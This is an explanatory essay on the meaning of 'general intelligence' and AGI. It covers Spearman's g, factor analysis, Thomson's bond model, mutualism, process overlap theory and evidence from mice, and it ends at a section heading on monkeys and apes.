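# Is There Such a Thing as General Intelligence, and Must It Reason as People Do?

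## What do "general intelligence", "strong AI" and "human-style reasoning" mean?

General intelligence is the ability to handle many kinds of mental problem rather than just one. Psychologists have used the term since the early twentieth century to describe how people differ. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later borrowed it for a machine they hoped to build, one at least as versatile as a person, and since the 2000s many have called such a machine artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had already said much the same about his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or named a test for it.

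*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions of "intelligence". In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) reports that AI researchers hotly dispute whether "AGI" means anything coherent. Part of that dispute is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using the same term to mean different things.

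### Three senses of "general"

The plainest sense of "general intelligence" is competence at many tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) turns this into a formula. It defines a model's generality as the average of its scores *f*(*t*) over tasks *t* drawn from a distribution Q, which sets the weight of each task. The scores are on a scale common to all the tasks. The formula does not require a single underlying ability behind the scores.

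How general a system is depends on Q, however. If all the tasks are sums, a pocket calculator is perfectly general. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) handles this problem by taking five broad domains from a standard psychological classification of human abilities and scoring a model 0, 0.5 or 1 in each. This is a reasonable choice, but it builds human abilities into the measure. An average also hides how scores vary across tasks. A model that gets half marks on every task has the same average as one that gets full marks on half the tasks and zero on the rest.

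In practice, researchers estimate competence with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a known scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare different systems. It measures what a system achieved, but not how much preparation that took.

The second sense of "general", the ability to learn new tasks, differs from the first in that nobody has prepared the machine for those tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares two old definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. The other definition, a paraphrase of Minsky's contemporary John McCarthy, requires machines to do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. Engineers could meet Minsky's definition by programming ten thousand separate skills by hand,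 but the resulting machine might still be unable to do a new task.

The third sense comes from psychology and relies on correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measurements rise and fall together. Height and shoe size correlate positively, since tall people tend to have big feet. At 1 the two measurements move in perfect step, at 0 they have no tendency to move together, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. We can't tell from the number why they move together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on quite different mental tests correlate positively, and proposed a single factor behind them, which he called *g* for "general intelligence".

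A factor of this kind describes differences within a population, unlike competence or learning ability, which a single person or machine can have. In a crate of calculators with fading batteries, suppose that the weaker the battery, the more errors a calculator makes in addition, subtraction and multiplication. Scores on the three operations would correlate strongly across the crate, and a statistician would find a common factor, even though the calculators could do nothing but arithmetic. If everyone alive were equally good at everything, people would be broadly competent, but there would be no correlations to compute because their scores wouldn't differ.

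*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning, including variety of goals and variety of input data. For most purposes, though, it is enough to distinguish competence, learning ability and a common factor.

### A calculator, a chess master and a child

Level of performance is a separate matter from all of this. A pocket calculator far outdoes any person at arithmetic, has no breadth and learns nothing. A chess master plays at a very high level too, and her rating says little about how well she cooks or speaks Portuguese. It does say something about her ability to learn, because, as Chollet observes, nobody is born knowing chess. She had to acquire the skill with abilities that could have gone into other skills. A chess program of equal strength supports no such inference, since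 the ability to turn a blank start into good chess may have belonged to its programmers. (Even for people the inference is a loose one. By Chollet's own reasoning practice can buy skill, so a master who took thirty years to get there has shown less learning ability than one who took five.)

A six-year-old who picks up card games after two rounds and a new language within a year may have greater learning ability than a calculator or a chess master. She can do few things today, and she loses to the calculator at sums and to the master at chess.

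Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are neural networks, which are very large formulas with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train an LLM to predict text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can write by producing a fragment, adding it to the passage and repeating. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions, work through problems in steps and use other software. Musser (2026) remarks in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that early LLMs were general although barely articulate. They had wide breadth at a low level, which made them the opposite of a calculator.

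Separating these dimensions resolves some disagreements. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who holds that AGI arrived with language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He also quotes Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, who objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet first. They could both be right, since Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth and Bach about learning.

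### Three ways of being human-like

"Human-like" is also ambiguous, because it can describe a system's answers or the process that produces them. A schoolgirl and a calculator both answer 391 when asked for 17 times 23. The girl multiplies 17 by 20, then by 3, and adds 340 and 51, while the calculator runs a fixed routine on binary digits.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn that have been in use since the 1980s. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also do it by the same step-by-step procedure built from the same basic operations. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only weak equivalence.

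A recent LLM named Centaur shows that a model can predict people's behaviour without reasoning as they do. Its developers trained it further on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It then predicted behaviour in tasks outside its training better than models that scientists had designed for those tasks. Yet it often still predicts people's original choices after researchers remove the task instructions or replace them with misleading ones. People's choices depend on the instructions, so a model that reasoned as they do should predict different choices when the instructions change. Richardson and colleagues conclude that Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to human cognition, meaning that it may reproduce people's behaviour but not the process behind it.

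Human-style reasoning means solving problems by the kinds of steps people use, not merely reaching the same answers. It is hard to say how similar the steps must be. Pylyshyn's standard is so strict that Richardson and colleagues think no LLM is likely to meet it or needs to. They propose a looser one, a match on seven broad features such as trial and revision, tolerance of uncertainty and feedback from the material. Described that broadly, though, a honeybee swarm choosing a nest site goes through the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision as a mathematician. Anyone who claims that a machine does or does not reason as people do therefore has to specify the level of detail at which they are comparing the two.

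A machine can also resemble people in the range of tasks it covers, whatever its answers or methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" in this sense, to mean a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and adds that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of them. A system can therefore cover the human range and still have very different strengths from a person. The human range also doesn't include every task. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) imagines a customer whose new human-level AI fails at two tasks, and whose supplier explains that most people can't do them either.

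### "Strong AI" and "AGI"

The philosopher Searle (1980) introduced the term "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, with understanding and other mental states, and that its program thereby explains human cognition. He contrasted this with "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He rejected strong AI using the Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules but understands no Chinese.

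Strong AI in Searle's sense concerns whether a program understands, not how many kinds of task it can do. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. The program was very narrow, but it was still reasonable to ask whether it understood the story.

In looser use, "strong AI" means AI at or above the human level, and "weak AI" means any existing AI below it. The reference publisher EBSCO classes chess programs, chatbots and self-driving cars as "weak AI". Searle would have called this a category mistake, because he used the term for a view about what computers are good for, not a kind of machine. A machine could do every job a person can without having an inner life, which would make it strong AI in the loose sense but not in Searle's. *Large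 language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) reserves "strong AI" for systems with real mental states and uses "AGI" for broad ability.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that new technologies could upset the military balance between states. By advanced AGI he meant machines that are at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace people in practically any industrial or military operation. They might copy the brain, but they need not, and they need not be conscious. He required a human-like range of abilities, judged by whether the machines could replace people at work, and deliberately left open how they would do it.

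Hardly anyone noticed. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities and wanted something less provocative than their working title, "Real AI". Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's and later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", apparently without knowing of Gubrud. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, explains that "strong AI", then the futurist Ray Kurzweil's preferred term, had two drawbacks. It implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed unfair to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion. And it already had Searle's meaning. (Goertzel's summary of that meaning is a little off. He describes it as the idea that we should credit a mind to anything that behaves as if it had one, whereas Searle defined it by the program a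 computer runs.)

Goertzel also liked that the term "AGI" recalled the psychologists' *g*. The resemblance has done some harm, because it suggests that AGI and *g* are the same thing, which nobody had shown. At the same time, he conceded that no real system will ever be totally general.

### What researchers say makes a system intelligent

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers about what they mean by "intelligence". Between November 2024 and January 2025, they recruited through social media and mailing lists and received 303 complete responses, mostly from academics, in fields that included language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and linguistics. They had drawn ten criteria from the literature, starting with Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions. Respondents selected the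 criteria that mattered to their own use of the word, then those they thought current LLM-based systems lacked.

| Criterion | Working definition in the survey | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Handling new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | Making sense of new environments or novel tasks | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | Logical inference | 83% | 59% |
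| Knowledge acquisition | Gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | Solving specific problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | Anticipating events and organising actions | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | Extracting useful information from the environment | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | Accomplishing defined objectives | 55% | 32% |
| Environment interaction | Being embedded in a physical or virtual environment | 45% | 43% |
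| Embodiment | Being situated in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

Respondents chose the two criteria about novelty, generalization and adaptability, more often than problem solving in a familiar domain, which a chess engine does well. They seem to have had in mind something closer to learning ability than a stock of skills. Those who chose generalization were also clearly more likely to choose adaptability, though far from certain to. The correlation between the two choices was 0.45, the strongest of any pair.

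Reasoning did not correlate strongly with either. The survey defined reasoning as logical inference and did not specify how a system carries it out, so the 83% who chose it were not choosing *human-style* reasoning.

About 71% of respondents said that the LLM-based systems of the time were not intelligent, and about 60% expected to say the same of future systems built on similar technology. When Højer and colleagues asked about a range of animals and machines, LLMs ranked between ants and amoebas. These answers concern models that are now about two years old, which is a long time in this field. The answers about criteria should stay relevant longer. Only 16.2% named creating intelligent technology as a research goal, and they were more likely than the rest to call existing systems intelligent. About 62% thought that no adequate test of intelligence exists.

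The volunteers were probably more interested in the subject than the average researcher, and they may have meant different things by the words they ticked. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them left just after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers struggle to specify what they mean by "intelligence". They may be right, but people abandon online questionnaires for many reasons.

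Defining these terms more clearly still leaves three questions open. Do broad competence, quick learning and the pattern in human test scores share a source, or is "general intelligence" one name for several things? Does general intelligence require human-style reasoning, or can a system do the full range of tasks people can, and more, by quite different means? And is it a specific enough goal that engineers could tell whether they had reached it?

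## Does one general ability lie behind human test scores?

Psychologists first proposed a single general ability to explain a pattern in schoolchildren's marks. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, studied two English schools. At a village school he measured how small a difference in pitch, brightness or weight 24 children could detect, and set the results beside ratings of their cleverness in class and their common sense outside it. At a boys' preparatory school he had examination results in four subjects, a pitch test and a ranking for musical talent. Among the boys who took music lessons, 22 in all, the six measures correlated like this:

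| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation in the table is positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have since found it in many other sets of mental tests. Musical talent even correlates more strongly with classics than with telling two notes apart. The measures also follow an order, with classics correlating most strongly with the rest, French next, and the others steadily less.

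Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are, so Spearman corrected for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the correlation between separate attempts to measure the same thing. In the village school, intelligence ratings and sensory tests correlated at 0.38 on average, with reliabilities of 0.55 and 0.25, so the corrected correlation was 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of marks on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to the expected 1.00.

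The formula is sound, but dividing by a reliability as low as 0.25 magnifies chance variation in a sample of 24 children, and no true correlation can exceed 1. Spearman nonetheless concluded that the general element in intelligence was the same as the general element in the senses. He wrote that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they share "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Much of the argument since then has been about whether there is one such function or a group of them.

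### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis describes many correlated scores by a few underlying variables, or factors. The simplest version has one factor, *g*. Put every test on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that a person's score on test *i* has two parts:

*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*g* + *s*ᵢ

Here *g* is the person's standing on the general factor, and *s*ᵢ is whatever is specific to that test, including luck. The test's loading, *λ*ᵢ, equals its correlation with *g*. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another, then *g* is the only link between any two tests, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

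Take four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the rest follow in the same way:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | 0.56 | | |
| Test 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Test 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations within the two pairs gives the same product each time. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 times that between tests 3 and 4 is 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168. The other two splits give 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, which are also 0.168. The products must be equal because each contains all four loadings exactly once. Spearman used this equality as his test for a single general factor.

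Researchers with real data work backwards, from correlations to loadings. For test 1, they multiply its correlations with tests 2 and 3 and divide by the correlation between those two, which gives 0.56 × 0.48/0.42 = 0.64, the square of its loading, 0.8. If one factor accounts for the table, any other pair of tests will give the same answer. In real samples the answers differ a little, so they use a computer to find the loadings that fit best. For Spearman's four school subjects, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close to equal for a sample of 22 boys.

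The square of a test's loading is the share of the differences in its scores that *g* accounts for. In the example the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, an average of about 44%. The psychologist Ian Deary puts the figure for a varied battery of real tests at 40–50%. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between people. It gives a higher figure, 57% for the same four tests, because it makes no separate allowance for what is specific to each test.

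When all the correlations in a table are positive (a positive manifold), principal component analysis always produces a leading component on which every test loads positively, so finding this general component adds no evidence beyond the positive correlations themselves. The equality of the products is a further claim, which can be false even when all the correlations are positive.

### The case for *g*

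The single-factor theory failed, at least in its pure form, because tests with similar content correlate more strongly than a single factor allows. Spearman had seen this when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones and found that what the Latin pair had in common correlated with what the French pair had in common at only 0.86. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone described test scores with seven separate abilities and no general one. But these abilities correlated with one another, so a general factor reappeared one level above them.

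The usual compromise is a hierarchy with *g* at the top. Below it are broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (working out new problems), crystallized knowledge (what a person has learned), processing speed and short-term memory, and below those are many narrow skills. John Carroll based this arrangement on a large survey of factor-analytic studies in 1993. Psychologists now call it the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, although Raymond Cattell and John Horn's own model had broad abilities but no *g*.

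*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* collects the main evidence in favour of *g*. The positive manifold appears across populations and cultures. (Similar patterns appear in mice and in the scores of AI models, and *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports one in pigeons.) *g* also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. When the same people take different test batteries that were built independently to measure different things, the *g* from one battery correlates with the *g* from another at more than 0.95.

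This last result is the most impressive of them. If *g* depended on which puzzles a test designer chose, people's standing on it would change from battery to battery, and it hardly does. The share of variance *g* accounts for is less impressive than it sounds. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* reports that a dominant general factor accounts for 41–64% of the variance in measures of cognitive ability, and another accounts for 40–50% in measures of personality. Few people conclude from this that a single quantity underlies everyone's personality. Job satisfaction and physical ability also have such factors.

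Writing on selection for education and work, Lubinski (2025) describes valid indicators of future performance as predictively unbiased, meaning that a given score forecasts about the same performance whichever group a person belongs to. He adds that average scores still differ between demographic groups, so questions of fairness persist. But useful prediction doesn't require a single cause. A cost-of-living index, for example, helps to predict wage demands, though it is only a weighted sum of the prices of bread, rent and other goods and services.

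*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes two meanings of *g*. Statistical *g*, which the paper calls "psychometric *g*", is a summary of the correlations, and almost everyone accepts it. Causal *g*, which it calls "psychological *g*", is a single property of the mind or brain that produces the correlations. Spearman suggested that this property was mental energy. Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of *g* later in the century, suggested processing speed or neural efficiency, and others have proposed a network linking the frontal and parietal lobes. All the evidence so far is for statistical *g*. Whether there is a causal *g* depends on whether anything else could produce the same correlations.

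### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that something else could. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice in place of minds. He invented ten "tests", and a boy's score on each was the total of a particular set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, which made the scores correlate, but no die counted towards more than five of the ten. There was no general factor, because Thomson had built the thing himself and left it out. He and his students then threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys, 5,220 in all, and applied Spearman's own criterion. A value near 1 was supposed to prove a general factor, and the dice gave 1.04. (Corrected figures can overshoot.)

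Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged in advance which dice the tests shared. This was true, but Spearman's criterion still could not distinguish a general factor from a well-chosen set of overlaps. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction. He claimed only that Spearman's calculations did not settle the question.

Thomson later found that the overlaps between tests can arise by chance. In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951), he supposes that the mind can form many small, independent "bonds", which might be neural connections, habits or pieces of knowledge. Each test uses a random share of these bonds, and a person scores well by having many of the ones it uses.

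Suppose there are 10,000 bonds. Test 1 calls on 64% of them and test 2 on 49%, or 6,400 and 4,900. If both selections are random, about 64% of test 2's bonds will also belong to test 1, which makes 3,136 in common. The correlation is the number in common divided by the square root of the product of the two totals, or 3,136/√(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56. In general, for shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *N* bonds:

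*r*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂*N*/√(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

If the four tests have shares of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, the square roots are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so every correlation matches the earlier table and all three products are again 0.168. The same table therefore fits both a single general ability and thousands of unrelated bits. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) compares modern versions of the two models and finds them statistically indistinguishable, though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

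Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman. He argues that since any bond may contribute to any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has assumed *g* piece by piece. Thomson's model partly supports him. In it, the total number of bonds a person has correlates with test 1 at √0.64 = 0.8, which is exactly the test's loading on *g*, so *g* corresponds to that total. But the bonds are unrelated, and nothing in the brain has to raise or lower them all together. Tredoux also objects that hard problems need steps in the right order, which a collection of bonds can't supply. That would be a serious flaw in an account of how people think, but Thomson, who never settled what a bond was, was trying to explain why scores correlate.

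Some findings count against the random version. Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck pointed out that a few very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although a narrow test should draw on few bonds. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks are nearly the same. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Thomson's partial answer was that tests may sample particular regions of the mind rather than the whole of it. This makes the theory more believable but also harder to refute.

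### Abilities that help one another grow

Thomson's bonds never affect one another. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, begin with abilities that do. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies make more of her memory. Ecologists already had equations for species that help one another to flourish, and van der Maas and colleagues adapted them:

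d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of a mental process, *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. The first half of the equation gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at *K*ᵢ. The second half adds the boosts from all the other processes, where *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly process *j* boosts process *i*. When growth stops, the equation reduces to *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each process ends at its own limit plus the boosts from the others.

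They simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each and drew every limit independently, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. Without mutual help, the final levels did not correlate. When they set every *M*ᵢⱼ to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well. They also ran a version without mutual help in which the limits correlated from the start, as a causal *g* would make them, and the correlations were again close to 0.5.

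The equation for the final levels shows where the correlations come from. If one person's limit for one process is 1 point higher, that process ends 1.14 points higher and each of the other fifteen ends 0.19 points higher. These gains add up across the sixteen processes, so a person with a few high limits is above average all round. Two people can have the same high *g*, one because of an excellent memory and the other because of a gift for language. Van der Maas and colleagues also made processes help each other more within groups than between them, which produced a hierarchy with four group factors and a general factor above them.

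One weakness of the simulation is that van der Maas and colleagues chose the strengths of the links by hand. It shows that mutual help among processes can produce a positive manifold, but doesn't establish that this happens in people. It also doesn't rule out a causal *g*, since the processes' limits might be correlated in real people even if the processes also help one another.

### A few processes that most tests need

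Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway returned to Thomson's idea of overlap in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), but with processes that psychologists can name. These are mainly executive processes, such as holding attention on a goal and suppressing distractions. Burgoyne (2022) explains how this overlap produces both *g* and the broad abilities. Nearly all tests require processes from the same general pool, so they all correlate. Two verbal tests also require the same verbal processes, so they correlate more strongly with each other than with a spatial test. Thomson treated all bonds alike, whereas *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* notes that in process overlap theory people use the general processes more often than the specific ones.

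The theory also treats executive processes as a bottleneck. To solve an item, a person must get through both its executive part and its verbal or spatial part, so the two probabilities multiply. Someone with a 90% chance on the verbal part and a 50% chance on the executive part solves the item only 45% of the time, and a better vocabulary could raise that to 50% at most. This would explain why test scores correlate more strongly among low scorers, since a weak executive process lowers scores on all the tests. Kovacs and Conway also simulated test data from these assumptions, without including a general ability, and a model with *g* at the top still fitted the data.

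Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ score is an index of several specific abilities and does not reflect an underlying general one. Schneider and McGrew (2019), in *Process Overlap Theory is a Milestone Achievement Among Intelligence Theories*, compare the result to a Zen riddle in which general intelligence doesn't exist and psychologists are remarkably good at measuring it. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016) argues instead that the theory strengthens the case for *g*. The disagreement is partly about words. If five executive processes enter into nearly every test, they fit Spearman's phrase "group of Functions." One psychologist can call that group *g*, and another can say that there is no *g*, only five processes.

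### Evidence from development and the brain

Researchers can't decide between the theories by collecting more tables of the same kind, because the theories can predict the same scores. They need to track how abilities develop, interfere with particular processes, or find a cause in the brain.

Evidence from child development gives mutualism some support. In 1949 the psychologist Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's test results in their first three years and their results at 18, though scores from 11 onwards were good predictors. Van der Maas and colleagues' mutualism model produces the same pattern, because its starting levels have no effect on the final ones. A believer in causal *g* can plausibly reply that tests for babies measure something else. Testing the same young people repeatedly is a more direct check. Those with larger vocabularies later gain more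 in abstract reasoning, and those who reason better gain more vocabulary. A mutualism model accounts for these gains better than a single growing factor does.

But the simplest mutualism model is probably wrong as well, because it has the same links at every age. *Beyond Structure and Change* finds that the links between processes changed during development and were more general in some phases than in others. In some phases the bottleneck was higher-order reasoning or the ability to relate several pieces of information. This conflicts with a simple version of process overlap theory, which might suggest that attention and executive control drive change throughout.

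Experiments on adults have produced mixed results for process overlap theory. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that people did worse on abstract pattern puzzles when a simultaneous task burdened executive control, but not when it only took up storage for sounds or images. This fits the theory, but it would fit equally well if executive control were itself a single general ability.

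*The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information* offers the theory less support. It estimates how quickly people gather the information they need for a decision in a range of executive tasks. One factor was enough to describe the differences between people, whereas the theory suggests there should be several distinct processes. The study identifies this factor with general speed, which is close to one of Jensen's candidates for a causal *g*.

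Nobody has found a single cause of *g* in the brain. Tredoux gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence among adults, so brain size accounts for roughly 16% of the differences in intelligence. Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) observed that speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency all play a part, but that psychologists generally accept none of them as *the* cause. Genetic work since then hasn't found one either. *Multivariate genomic architecture of cortical thickness and surface area at multiple levels* uses a genetic version of *g* that de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2020) had identified from seven tests, some with more than 300,000 participants. The genetic overlap between this *g* and the structure of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, varies from one part of the cortex to another. That counts against *g* being a uniform quality of the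 whole cortex, though it could still come from a particular network or from a great many small causes.

In 2025 J. Jay Gargus and Richard Haier proposed a route to a molecular biology of intelligence. In *Those Evenings of the Brain*, Deary, Harris and colleagues (2025) replied that they were working in the same direction, and that the proposal had identified some biological leads that *might* help. That claim is modest, given that the search has lasted 121 years. Thomson and van der Maas would expect researchers' failure to find a single cause so far, but it is only weak evidence for their view, because a single cause could exist and still be hard to find.

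### Is *g* a thing?

The best-known attack on *g* came from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), he accused Spearman and his successors of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. He argued that the mathematics didn't justify this, because a table of correlations between tests doesn't determine which factors an analyst should use to describe it. An analyst can describe the same table equally accurately with a general factor and some leftovers or, like Thurstone, with several abilities and no general factor, so the table can't prove that *g* is real.

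Defenders reply that Thurstone's abilities correlate with one another, so a factor analysis of those abilities produces *g* again. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a change of method removes the general pattern. The pattern is also a fact about people, since arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. Thomson worked out that the average correlation among ten tests can't fall below about −0.11, but it could mathematically be zero.

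Tredoux goes further and questions whether reification is a mistake at all, since scientists often propose unseen causes and some, such as genes, turn out to exist. Thomson's bonds are unseen causes too, so he reified thousands of things where Spearman reified one. This argument is fair up to a point, but biologists did more than show that genes *would* explain inheritance. They found genes, and could then say what a gene was made of and what happened if they changed it. Research on *g* has not reached that stage. Gould's charge of reification doesn't affect statistical *g*, but it is reasonable against anyone who treats causal *g* as established.

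### Differences between people and processes inside them

Even if *g* were shown to be a cause, it would be a cause of differences between people, which is not the same as a mechanism that people think with. A correlation across a group can be the reverse of the relationship within each member. Experienced typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy rise together across a group of typists. Yet any one of them who tries to type faster will make more mistakes.

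*Beyond Structure and Change* makes a similar distinction for children. *g* describes well how each child's level compares with that of other children, but this does not mean that *g* organises the changes within any one child, and in this study it did not do so by itself. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) trace the problem to an old division in psychology between researchers who study how minds work in general and those who study how people differ. They want models of the processes inside individuals that also explain the correlations found across individuals.

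Factor analysis can also miss a general mechanism altogether, because it detects only differences between people. All human beings might share a powerful general-purpose way of learning and differ only in memory, speed and schooling. They would rely mainly on that way of learning in every test, but the correlations between their scores would not reveal it.

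## Is there intelligence without language or human reasoning in nature?

Other animals have nothing like human language, so any general intelligence they have must work without it. Researchers can also test whether intelligence depends on language by studying people who have lost language after a stroke but kept other abilities.

Biologists look for general intelligence in a species much as Spearman did in schoolboys, by checking whether animals that do well on one test also do well on others.

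### A general factor in mice

In 2003 the neuroscientist Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks. The mice had to learn to fear a signal that came before a shock, stay put to avoid something unpleasant, run a maze, find food by smell and swim to a hidden platform. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* explains that the tasks used different senses and movements, and that the researchers chose a genetically mixed strain so that the animals would differ. Scores on all five tasks correlated positively, and one factor accounted for 38% of the differences between mice.

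That percentage makes mice and people look more alike than they are. Five unrelated tests would give five components, each accounting for 20% of the variance, and with only 56 animals chance alone typically raises the largest to nearly 30%. A share of 38% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.2 between tests, which is weak. Human batteries give a similar percentage, but usually from more tests, and with ten tests the average correlation has to be about 0.33 to reach 40%.

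The replications are more convincing. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* reports 41–42% in two new groups of 30 mice, and the figure was again 38% in a study of 241 mice.

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews this work and discusses whether the factor might be something other than intelligence, such as physical fitness or calmness. Matzel's group had tested this by taking 21 further measurements from 43 mice, including swimming speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. Physical abilities and fear did not explain the factor. Mice with high scores explored more, but when researchers gave mice an anti-anxiety drug, the animals explored more without learning any better. High-scoring mice were also better at searching a complex maze efficiently and at using elimination to work out what an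 unfamiliar item meant.

In a commentary on Burkart and colleagues, Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea suggest that because most animal tests require trial and error, an animal that quickly associates any cue with any reward will do well on all of them. They doubt that this ability is "anything we would want to call intelligence". They add that pigeons use association alone to solve problems that people tend to solve by finding a rule.

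Whether this is an objection depends on what "general intelligence" means. It is a serious one if the mouse factor is supposed to reflect reasoning. But an animal that quickly learns many kinds of new things has general learning ability, even if it never reasons. The pigeons may be the best natural example of reaching the same answers as people by a different process, though on simple problems.

The pattern did not appear in two other studies of mice. Charles Locurto and colleagues tested 60 laboratory mice, and the leading component explained only 19% of the variance. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* found no significant correlations between tasks in a wild population, and a leading component that explained 20.4%. The usual rule of thumb requires at least 30%, with every task contributing positively.

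### Monkeys, apes and whole species

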